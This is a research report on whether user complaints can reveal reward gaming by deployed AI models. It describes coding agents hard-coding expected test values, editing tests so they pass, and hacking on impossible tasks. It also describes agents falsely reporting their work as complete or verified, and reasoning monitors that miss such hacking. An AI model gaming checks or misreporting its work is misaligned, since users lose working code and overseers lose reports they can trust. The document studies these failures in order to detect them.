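# User complaints as evidence of reward gaming in deployed AI models

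## What a complaint records and what it leaves out

Reward gaming, which researchers more often call reward hacking, occurs when an AI model scores well on the signal its developer trained it on but fails at the goal the signal stood for. Developers look for it during training, where they control the tasks and can test the answers. They mostly cannot do so once the model is in use, because they have no way to measure each user's goal. Some users complain by pressing a thumbs-down button, filing a bug report, writing to customer support or posting on social media. Complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and took the trouble to report it. Whether complaints can be used to estimate how common gaming is depends first on what they contain and on who never sends one.

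### A gamed answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that computes the area under any curve, and supplies a few tests, one of which expects 0.333 for the curve x² between 0 and 1. A sound solution adds up thin slices under the curve, which works for this curve and for others. A gamed solution checks whether the curve is x² and, if it is, returns 0.3333333333. This function passes every test, but it also returns 0.3333333333 for x² between 0 and 2, where the area is about 2.667. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows a nearly identical line in a program written by the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic calls this hard-coding, meaning that the program outputs the expected values directly.

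The tests here act as a proxy reward, a measurable signal that training uses in place of the real goal. Gaming mostly arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a human rater scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the procedure uses only the score, it reinforces a hard-coded answer as much as a real one if both score equally well. The model can then keep hard-coding answers in deployment, where they aren't scored.

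A true reward would measure how well an answer met the user's actual goal. In the laboratory, a developer can get fairly close to one. Anthropic, for example, ran its models' solutions through extra tests hidden from the models, which exposes solutions built around the visible tests. Hidden tests are still a proxy, but they are harder to game. Deployed models usually lack even this check, because no one has written hidden tests for each user's task, and the request may leave out much of what the user wants.

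Reading the conversations afterwards is of limited help. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) set out to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations as failed or not, and found that thoroughly reviewing just one can take extensive research and often requires an AI's help. They used two strong language models to do the labelling. When the models worked from the raw transcripts, their agreement on whether a conversation had failed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). Kappa rose to 0.84 when they worked from a short list of signals, such as user frustration, instead of the text. This agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

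Ordinary monitoring does not fill the gap either. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in the systems that run language models, separates loud failures, such as crashes and error codes, from silent ones, where the server returns its normal success code but the answer is wrong. A hard-coded function is a silent failure. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are scarce in issue trackers because most deployments cannot detect them.

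Complaints are useful despite their faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared answers that a model revised with and without access to a user's feedback, partly on synthetic data where they knew the correct result. Revisions with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often. But when the fix depended on the feedback, language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse answer, apparently because they lacked the user's information about the goal.

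### Where complaints go

What a complaint records varies a good deal with the channel, even within one company's products.

When a user presses thumbs up or down in the Claude apps, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic detaches the rating from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects the user, but presumably also makes it hard for an analyst to tell ten unhappy users from one who left ten ratings. In ChatGPT, rating a response may also allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a developer trains on ratings, the complaint channel becomes part of the proxy reward.

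Other ratings record much less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes asks users how the session is going and stores only their rating, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A separate prompt may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, which Claude Code uploads only if the user agrees. Without the transcript, the developer can tell from a low rating that the user was unhappy but can't inspect what happened in the session.

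Coding tools also have commands for reporting problems. In Claude Code, the feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and the user can also choose to open a public report. The equivalent command in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends logs to its maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. In the Codex app, the user decides whether to attach the session and receives a session ID to share with the team, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting*. These are the most useful reports a developer gets for detecting gaming, because someone at the company can open the code and find the line responsible.

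A support message contains the user's own account of the problem, which the company can read but outsiders cannot. It may not include the model's answer unless the user pasted it in.

Public issue trackers, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub, are lists of reported problems where anyone can read the description, the discussion and the developer's replies. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) used these trackers to classify 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI by hand. They traced 37.3% to errors in configuration, integration or APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The symptoms users described most often were API errors, terminal problems and failed commands. They remark in passing that wrong output from the model itself is "rarely reported by users". This is limited evidence, because their own sorting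 may have removed some of these reports. They kept only closed issues that they judged to be real defects, and they did not count a model's inaccuracy as a bug unless it recurred consistently.

Posts on social media are also open to everyone, but they contain only what the user chose to type or screenshot. The developer may not come across a post, and usually can't match it to a session if they do. Outsiders can study the trackers and the posts, but the ratings, logs and support messages stay inside the company.

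### From the answer to the complaint

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes how an injury becomes a legal dispute. The injured person has to perceive the injury (naming), hold someone responsible for it (blaming), and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). The paper gives the example of a shipyard worker with asbestosis who for years took it for granted that anyone who installed insulation would end up short of breath. Most injuries that never become disputes drop out at the early stages, according to the paper, and naming "may be the critical transformation". This account fits complaints about software well, but it was written about workers and consumers, so for AI it is only a hypothesis, though one with respected scholarship behind it.

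The programmer with the hard-coded function would have to read the code or try a curve and interval that the tests left out to notice the problem. Many people do neither. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of conversational AI. One described his checking as "more of a gut check", and another admitted to pasting output in unread when time was short. The error may surface months later, in front of a colleague who never saw the conversation. Gaming is probably harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because gamed behavior survives training by satisfying a checker, and the user's check is often the same one. The programmer, for example, runs the same tests that the function was built to pass.

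Potts and Sudhof made the largest attempt to count unnoticed failures. Of 100,000 conversations, they labeled 62,557 as failures of some kind. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. In one frequent type, which they call the silent mismatch, the model pursues a different goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that the user does not object. The share of users who failed to notice is surely below 79%, because the most frequent type is the walkaway, in which the conversation simply stops, and some of those users will have seen the problem and left. Also, 63% of the conversations consist of a single request, so they have no later turn in which the user could object. Among the longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign of a problem drops to 50%. The study covers failures of every kind, with no separate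 count for gaming, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. But these were single-turn exchanges in which no user saw the new answer, so the second result is weak evidence about whether people notice failures.

Noticing a failure does not lead to a useful complaint if the user blames the wrong thing. A programmer who gets 0.333 instead of 2.667 may suspect the input, the units or their own code. Chatbot users often suspect their own wording; Sharma and colleagues interviewed one who knew what he wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. Others may assume that these systems just work this way, and a person who believes that nothing can be done has no grievance as Felstiner and colleagues define the word.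 Users may also blame the model for faults outside it. One serving bug in *FailureAtlas* would show up as a vague, intermittent decline in "model quality" that nobody could trace to a cause, and a user would reasonably hold the model responsible.

Even a user who is sure that the model failed may not tell the company, because other options are quicker. People interviewed by Sharma and colleagues rephrased the request, started a new chat, switched to a rival model or fixed the output by hand. Most of the inexperienced users among them had not known that they could give feedback. Sharma and colleagues also cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which 3.89% contained feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong". Users typed this feedback to the model, so nobody at the company sees it unless someone looks for it.

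The most informative reports also require users to share the most private information. A ChatGPT user, o.auth, in *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, worried that the presence of the feedback buttons meant OpenAI was training on his conversations. Some feedback tools are also off by default. This is true of the feedback command in Claude Code for customers who reach the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and of feedback for organizations in OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out models. The people who can report most easily may therefore be quite different from those who cannot.

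### The complaint rate as a sum

These steps fit into one equation:

c = p·n·r + b

- c is the complaint rate: complaints divided by interactions over the same period.
- p is the prevalence of gaming, the share of all interactions in which the model's output was gamed.
- n is the noticing rate, the chance that a user who receives a gamed output sees that something is wrong.
- r is the reporting rate, the chance that a user who has noticed a failure reports it. Blame has no symbol of its own, so r also absorbs the users who noticed and then blamed themselves.
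- b is the rate of background complaints, those with causes other than gaming, such as outages, ordinary errors, price or tone.

The product n·r is the capture rate, the share of gamed outputs that produce a complaint. Because r applies only to people who have noticed the gaming, the product is correct even if noticing and reporting are not independent.

The equation does make one simplification, which is that background complaints are equally likely whether or not the output was gamed. Without it there would be two background rates, b₁ for gamed outputs and b₀ for all others, and the sum would be

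c = p·(n·r + b₁) + (1 − p)·b₀

This reduces to the shorter form when b₁ and b₀ are equal, but they could easily differ. Models may game most on hard tasks, where users also have more reason to complain about delays and ordinary mistakes, and that would push b₁ above b₀. Flattery pushes b₁ down, because users are less likely to complain about a model's tone when it has just agreed with them. If b₁ falls below b₀ by more than the capture rate, the complaint rate goes down as gaming spreads.

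Only c comes straight from the developer's records, and each channel has its own c, r and b. Moving a thumbs-down button can raise c with no change in the model. The noticing rate is the hardest unknown to measure, because asking people about a problem changes what they perceive. Felstiner and colleagues ran into this with asbestosis, where a researcher has to ask about symptoms to learn who is ill without knowing it. Similarly, a survey that asked users whether an answer had cheated them would prompt them to go back and check it.

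Separating p·n·r from b is no easier, since a complaint seldom shows whether the failure was gaming or an ordinary error. The programmer reports a wrong area in either case. Anyone describing a case of suspected gaming therefore has to state how the cause was established, whether from the code itself, an experiment on the training signal or the developer's own investigation.

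## Rating buttons in a Google coding assistant: how few users report, and who they are

Cider, a code editor that Google built for its own programmers, includes an AI assistant called Cider Chat that answers questions about code, explains errors and helps with ideas. Each answer has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the server logs the conversation whether or not the developer presses either one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used these logs to count how often developers rate an answer and to look for reactions that the ratings didn't capture.

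### Thumbs and tone in Cider Chat

The study covers nine weeks, from March 10 to May 11, 2025, when Cider Chat had more than 10,000 users. Nam and colleagues excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, a cut-off based on the median user, and randomly sampled 372 of the rest. These developers held about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages, or turns.

Developers rated about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations, 2% of the total. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything. At least two-thirds went nine weeks without pressing either button, although the average developer received almost a hundred answers. If the 200 ratings had been spread at random over all 6,300 conversations, few conversations would have received two, so someone who rates one answer is apparently quite likely to rate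 another. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' reluctance to interrupt their work, which is plausible, but the logs don't record why someone didn't rate an answer.

To find reactions that the buttons missed, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the tone of each developer message after the first on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Pasted error messages were often rated negative even when the developer had expressed no feeling. For negative messages, the researchers therefore used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, and the model rated only those words. They treated each score as a reaction to the answer just before it. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, so this method found reactions in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons did.

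Two of the researchers checked the scores by labeling a sample of 50 turns per category. The model's labels matched theirs for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral turns and 69% of positive turns, or 75% overall. The errors among neutral turns matter most because about three-quarters of the log was neutral. If a quarter of those turns expressed some feeling, the model missed more reactions than it found.

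Only 32 turns had both a rating and a tone other than neutral. The two signals agreed more often than expected by chance (p < 0.01), which is some evidence that tone tracks satisfaction, though the sample is very small. About 2,900 turns had a positive or negative tone, so developers rated about 1.1% of the answers they had visibly reacted to, roughly double the rate for all answers. This is a rough estimate of the reporting rate r. It combines praise with complaints and is affected by errors in the tone labels. A developer who has just told the assistant what went wrong also has less reason to press a button.

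Neither signal shows whether an answer was correct. Nam and colleagues warn that a correct answer may frustrate a user who does not understand it, and that a plausible but subtly wrong one may satisfy. Gamed answers are usually plausible but wrong. The programmer who received the hard-coded area function might well reply "great, now add comments", and the turn would count as positive. The method also cannot score the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. This leaves out about 6,300 answers, including any gamed function that a developer accepts before closing the chat.

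### How the rate changes with the product and the definition

Other products have very different rates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of a public research chatbot from Meta rated at least one message in 19% of conversations between August and November 2022, and that 31% of users gave a rating. Those users had agreed to share their data, and many presumably came to try out an experiment, which would make them more willing to rate messages than programmers working to a deadline. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed models, but its source is a 2025 disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

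Survey responses suggest far more frequent rating than the Cider logs do. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who had used the thumbs buttons, 23% said they did so most times they used ChatGPT, and 6% said every time. These claims don't necessarily contradict the logs, since someone who rates once per visit still leaves most of ChatGPT's answers unrated. But people probably also overestimate how often they rate, so a developer should not use a survey to estimate r.

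How much feedback a study finds depends as much on its definition of feedback as on the product. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations from two public collections. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The difference from the 8% in Cider Chat comes largely from what they counted. They treated calmly rephrasing a request, or asking for a label on a plot's axis, as negative feedback, while a tone score would rate both as neutral. When they had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same full conversations, it found only 36% of it, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Automatic counts of complaints inside conversations may therefore be far too low.

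Praise was a poor guide to quality, because users in both collections tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. This problem matters more when a developer trains on ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

Much negative feedback also has nothing to do with a fault in the answer. A user may ask for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mention that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real feedback into remarks that should apply to anyone asking the same question and remarks about one person's wishes. The model put 47.9% in the first group, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications they checked. If that split holds elsewhere, about half of the complaints that people type to a model belong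 to the background rate b.

### Who reports most

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of sampled ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November were thumbs-up, and warns that the raters are a self-selected group. These figures do not obviously fit analysts' common expectation that unhappy users will dominate ratings of AI models. Analysts often assume that AI users behave like web reviewers, who, according to research described in *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), are more likely to post after a very good or very bad experience than after a middling one.

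Most ratings can be positive even if displeased users are more likely to rate. Suppose that 90% of answers please the user and that a displeased user is three times as likely to rate as a pleased one. The thumbs-up share is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 75%. It would also be 75% if only three-quarters of answers pleased the user and everyone rated equally often, so the ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

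Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, describe the problem in general terms. For any topic, the developer sees how many ratings come in and what share are positive, but doesn't know the share of good answers or the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. In their simulation, 62.5% of answers were good, but the thumbs-up share fell to 26% when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. They estimated the true share of good answers to within 4 to 13 percentage points, but only by assuming in advance roughly how likely each group was to rate. The simulation also assumes that every rating of a bad answer is a thumbs-down, which fails for gaming because a user may sincerely give a gamed answer a thumbs-up.

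Less is known about the raters themselves than about how few they are:

- **The annoyed.** Cider developers who showed any reaction rated at about twice the average rate. The log contains only about 70 extremely negative turns, too few to say much about the very angry. Developers with a more negative tone in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to return in the next four (a correlation of 0.15), so some of the unhappiest users may leave before they complain.
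- **Experts.** That they report more is a conjecture. The closest evidence is the lack of awareness among inexperienced users, which Sharma and colleagues found in interviews with only five such people.
- **Heavy users.** They have more chances to complain, so they will file more complaints even if they rate no more often per answer. This inflates a raw count but does not bias a rate per interaction. Whether they also rate more often per answer is unknown, and the Cider study cannot show it, since Nam and colleagues excluded light users and did not compare the raters with the rest.

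A small group of users can file a large share of the reports. Suppose that 5% of users are experts, that everyone uses the product equally, and that experts are ten times as likely as other users to report a problem. For every 95 reports from the 95 non-experts in a group of 100 users, the 5 experts file 5 × 10 = 50, or 34% of the total of 145. If experts grew from 5% to 10% of users, the total per 100 users would rise from 145 to 190, an increase of 31% with no change in the model.

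The tenfold gap may differ between kinds of failure. Experts might be five times as likely to notice a gamed answer and twice as likely to report what they notice. Everyone notices a crash, so the gap for crashes would be only twofold, and experts would file 10 of 105 reports, or less than 10%. A developer that used crash reports to work out who its reporters are would underestimate how much it depends on experts to catch gaming. Gaming on tasks that only beginners bring would rarely be reported.

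### What stops people, and what a better form can change

Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers to good feedback: the model loses track of the goal and the user gives up (common ground); checking the answer takes too much effort (verifiability); the user can't put the problem into words (communication); or the user sends back too little to act on, such as "try again" (informativeness). Verifiability probably matters most for gaming, because it limits the noticing rate n.

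They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT's in which users can attach comments to a passage, compare versions side by side and have the model ask them to clarify. Twenty people did one writing task with each system. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that gave the model something specific to act on rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%. Messages more than doubled in length but were not significantly clearer, and nine of the twenty people still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

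The trial shows that the interface affects what people write, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch more gaming. Participants were writing from their own experience, so they knew what the text should say, and they were told to keep working with the system for at least 20 minutes. They also typed their feedback to the model, so the trial did not measure whether anyone would report more to the company.

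### Bug reports written with AI

A bug report takes far more work than a thumbs-down, though AI can now do much of that work. Even without AI's help, the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of bugs. Zhang and colleagues started with 26,675 issues, and the coding-tool bugs they classified made up only about one in seven. The rest were open issues, feature requests, duplicates, user mistakes and other entries outside their study.

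*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that people filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Language models labeled the reports, and human reviewers settled cases where two models disagreed. The share of reports with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because a reporter can use AI without mentioning it. The total number of reports stayed fairly stable, so there is no sign yet that easier writing has raised the reporting rate.

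In 2,508 of the 3,000 AI-involved reports, a person ran into the bug and then used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write it up. About 70% of these bugs came up in ordinary use, close to the 66% among reports with no known AI involvement. So a report of this kind still means much the same as before, that a user noticed a failure.

A detailed bug report is a less reliable sign of a careful user than it used to be. Liu, Lyu and colleagues found that about 51% of AI-involved reports were highly complete, against 34% of the others, and a gap of 8.7 percentage points remained when they compared reports within the same project and quarter. But project maintainers did not confirm AI-involved reports significantly more often. Using AI to reproduce the bug was associated with more than twice the odds of confirmation, while using it to write the report made no clear difference.

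The same number of reports can represent different numbers of real problems a few months apart. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward program for security reports in January 2026, when they could confirm fewer than 5% of reports as real vulnerabilities. By April, they could confirm around 16%.

In 396 reports an AI found the bug itself, and 372 of these date from the first nine months of 2026. About half came from reading source code and only 14% from using the program. By September such reports made up about 2.6% of the total. They do not fit the equation for complaints, because the bug may never have affected a user, and dividing their number by the number of interactions does not measure how often users notice a failure. These figures come mostly from ordinary software, so it is a guess whether complaints about AI models will change in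 the same way. An AI that reads code could well find a hard-coded function that every user had overlooked. Its report would be good evidence that gaming had occurred, but it would raise the complaint count even though users had not noticed any more failures.

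## Coding agents: hard-coded tests and false reports of success

Cider Chat gives its answer to a programmer, who decides what to do with it. A coding agent edits the project's files itself, runs the tests and reads the results, often over many steps, and then tells the programmer what it has done. It can therefore game the tests with code that only satisfies them, and it can claim in its report to have achieved more than it did. Most of the evidence on hard-coded tests comes from a model developer, and the best evidence on false reports comes from logs that programmers chose to publish.

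### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* discloses that the model occasionally passed tests by special-casing. Usually this meant hard-coding, as in the area function, but the model also changed some tests to match its code's output.

The model usually began by trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging the failures. After repeated failures, it sometimes added a special case for the test that still failed, often noting this in a code comment. Anthropic saw this mainly when the model could not find a complete solution, when edge cases did not fit into one, or when the tests contradicted each other.

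This pattern would push b₁ above b₀, because a programmer who has watched five attempts fail may well complain about those failures and never get to the special case. Anyone who reads the code should easily spot the gaming from the comments, but a programmer who looks only at the test results sees failing tests start to pass.

User testing did not find the behavior. Anthropic says this is because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after several attempts in particular kinds of agentic programming. Automated text classifiers found it in transcripts from the model's training. Anthropic attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning and partially mitigated it before launch. A claim of gaming needs this kind of evidence from the training process, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see the transcripts.

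Whether a developer finds gaming also depends on where it looks. Anthropic had classifiers read the model's reasoning on 9,833 prompts, drawn at random from a collection of human-written and synthetic requests. Similar monitoring had earlier uncovered some of the special-casing, but none appeared in this sample. An audit of ordinary conversations can evidently miss gaming that is concentrated in long coding sessions. Monitors that read the reasoning can also miss gaming that the model doesn't mention there. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the model questions that contained clues to the answer and measured how often it acknowledged them in its reasoning. The score for reward-hacking clues was zero on both sets of questions.

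Anthropic knew about special-casing before it released the model to the public, so complaints could not have alerted the company to it. They could have given some sense of how much special-casing was left. Anthropic wrote that its mitigations "significantly reduced" the behavior in typical use, but gave no rate before or after. A programmer's account of a hard-coded test in a real project would confirm only that the mitigations were partial, which Anthropic had already acknowledged. To learn how common the problem was, the company would also have needed to know how many programmers had received such code and not complained.

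Anthropic advised customers to watch for long runs of edits and tests on a single file, comments that suggest test-specific handling, and unexpected changes to test files. A developer with access to logs could count all of these without relying on user complaints, although legitimate debugging also produces long runs of edits and tests.

### Hack rates in later models

Three months after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that hard-coding had fallen from the earlier model by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. The tests were designed to provoke the behavior, so the results indicate that the new models were less inclined to hard-code, but they don't measure how often either generation did it for users.

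More recent cards give hacking rates on coding problems that have no honest solution, so any attempt to pass the tests is a hack. *Section 4a*, a web summary of the alignment chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview card that Anthropic published on April 7, 2026, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%. When the prompt told the models not to hack, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, such a prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. AllThings.How, a technology site, reports that Claude Opus 4.7's rate on impossible coding tasks was 45% by default and 12.5% with the prompt.

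All of the rates on impossible coding problems are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each is based on about 40 attempts. If so, the default rates for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 correspond to 15 and 18 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of the prompt on Opus 4.7 is large enough to take seriously even with so few attempts.

None of these figures is an estimate of p, the prevalence of gaming in use, because users rarely set impossible problems on purpose. Suppose that one coding task in a hundred is impossible, perhaps because of a faulty test, and that Mythos Preview behaves on those tasks as it did in Anthropic's evaluation. It would then game about 0.4% of all tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether one in a hundred is close to the true rate.

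Prompts also make complaint counts harder to interpret. If many customers add a line asking for general solutions, gaming and complaints may both fall steeply even though the model is the same. A developer comparing complaints about two models would need to know what instructions each had received.

These rates are somewhat dated. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as released on November 9, 2026, seven months after the Mythos Preview card.

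### False reports in recorded sessions

Most programmers who give an agent a task don't follow each step. They read the report at the end and may use it to decide whether to accept the work. A false report can therefore make them less likely to notice a hard-coded test or an unfinished job.

Evidence on how programmers respond comes largely from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. The sessions come from public projects whose developers installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish the logs. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

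Users in these sessions often object. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a report of failure or none of these. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% with interruptions included. In Cider Chat, only about 7% of turns had a negative tone, though tone scores leave out calm corrections. The users also differ. The most common type in SWE-chat is what Baumann and colleagues call the expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and closely corrects the agent's work, so the skew towards experts that affects ratings is probably strong here.

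Even these users leave much unsaid. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' commits, the saved versions of a project. Users chose not to commit much of the rest, sometimes presumably without telling the agent why.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what users object to in 5,785 SWE-chat sessions and 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass discarded nearly half as poorly supported. Of the 16,118 that remained, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstated the status of its own work. Two experts checked 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

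In one such episode, a developer asked the agent to verify that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and that the whole chain worked. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a column it needed. Most users who catch a false report do so by using the product.

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message over time, while the share of objections about self-reporting grew. That growth may reflect a shift in the tools developers used rather than a change in the agents. Self-reporting problems make up a larger share in command-line tools than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. The share also rose within each group, but neither rise was statistically significant.

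*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) defines an unfaithful claim as one that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. Yang, He and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' self-reporting annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims from 297 cases.

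An admission is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a sycophantic model might confess to a mistake it did not make. Yang and colleagues therefore compared every claim with the records of what the agent had done. They could classify 339 claims, and for the other 56 the records did not settle the matter. A claim could fall into more than one category:

- **Overstated success** (235 claims, 69.3%). The agent announced that something was complete or working when the records did not establish it.
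- **Misreported observations** (45 claims, 13.3%). The agent got a number, an action or the result of a check wrong.
- **Faulty explanations** (42 claims, 12.4%). The agent presented a guess about a cause as fact, or stated a technical rule that was wrong.
- **Misattributed evidence** (28 claims, 8.3%). The agent credited real work to the wrong file, version or source.

Some reports of success were false even though the agent's tests had really passed, so checking the test results would not have exposed the problem. In one case, the agent built a plugin and tested its start-up using a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong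 copy of the project, so the pull request (a proposed change that awaits approval) was still out of date.

These proportions describe only the false claims that users caught and agents admitted. Users probably catch overstated success more easily than other false claims, because they soon try to use what the agent has built. A wrong explanation of a bug may never lead to a problem that anyone can trace back to it. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all false reports.

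### Objections compared with an audit

Yang and colleagues also audited reports without relying on users to notice problems. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and excluded reports that were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify. One author checked the remaining 435 reports against the conversation and records up to that point, and another verified the annotations. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

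The same study tested FaithDetector, a tool built on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the records. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the audited reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Astra found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. We can calculate from these figures that about 480 of the claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations may share errors with the detector, but such a tool could extend an audit from hundreds of reports to every session.

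Ideally, one would divide the number of objections by the number of false reports to see how many of them users caught. The published counts do not allow it. Tang and colleagues don't give a separate count of self-reporting episodes for SWE-chat, though the 1,221 annotations are presumably that count, since Yang and colleagues drew their cases from SWE-chat. On that assumption there were about 21 objections per 100 sessions. The available figures then look like this:

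| What was counted | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User objections to an agent's account of its work | Tang and colleagues, from the annotations reused by Yang and colleagues | about 21 per 100 sessions |
| Objections that the agent conceded and the researchers could trace | Yang and colleagues | about 5 per 100 sessions |
| Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | Yang and colleagues | 37 per 100 reports |
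| Unfaithful claims | calculated from Yang and colleagues | about 20 per 100 claims |
| Sessions in which the agent oversold its success | research group Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues | 1.8 per 100 sessions |

The share of false reports that users catch can't be calculated from the 21% and 37% figures alone, because the first counts objections per session, the second counts reports, and a session may contain many reports. If each session had one report, users would have objected to at most 57% of the unfaithful ones (21 / 37). If each had three, and all were as unreliable as the sampled ones, there would be about 112 unfaithful reports per 100 sessions, and users would have objected to about 19%. Yang and colleagues do not publish the average number of reports per session.

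The auditors counted errors that a user might notice but not mention, such as a wrong total in a directory comparison that was still usable. But they judged each report only by the records that existed when the agent wrote it. A user who runs the program later can find a failure that doesn't appear in those records, and the auditors would have left the agent's claim unresolved. A developer therefore can't assume that the audit's count includes every valid complaint.

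The 1.8% for overselling, from the same collection, is about a twentieth of the audit's figure. Transluce counted whole sessions and presumably defined overselling much more strictly, while Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. Using one figure instead of the other as p in the complaint equation would give a very different capture rate.

Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report in a long session was less likely to be chosen than one in a short session. Some reports counted as clean also contained unresolved claims, which would make the figure too low. SWE-chat leaves out private company projects and probably many abandoned sessions, because the logging tool attaches sessions to commits and a user who gives up may never make one.

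### The cost of a challenge

When users did challenge a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3). The recorded time, which excludes the gaps before the user's next message, averaged 12.71 minutes (median 5.57), and a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. Some of this effort went into finishing work that the agent had wrongly reported as done, so the false report did not cause all of it.

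Yang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotion in 849 user messages from these cases, then reviewed its labels. They labeled 40.28% of the messages dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Much of the gap arises because they selected cases that contained a user's challenge. Without the first challenges, the share was still 30.71%. They did not match the comparison messages for the state of the work, so some of the remaining gap may reflect annoyance at software that kept failing rather than at how the agent described it.

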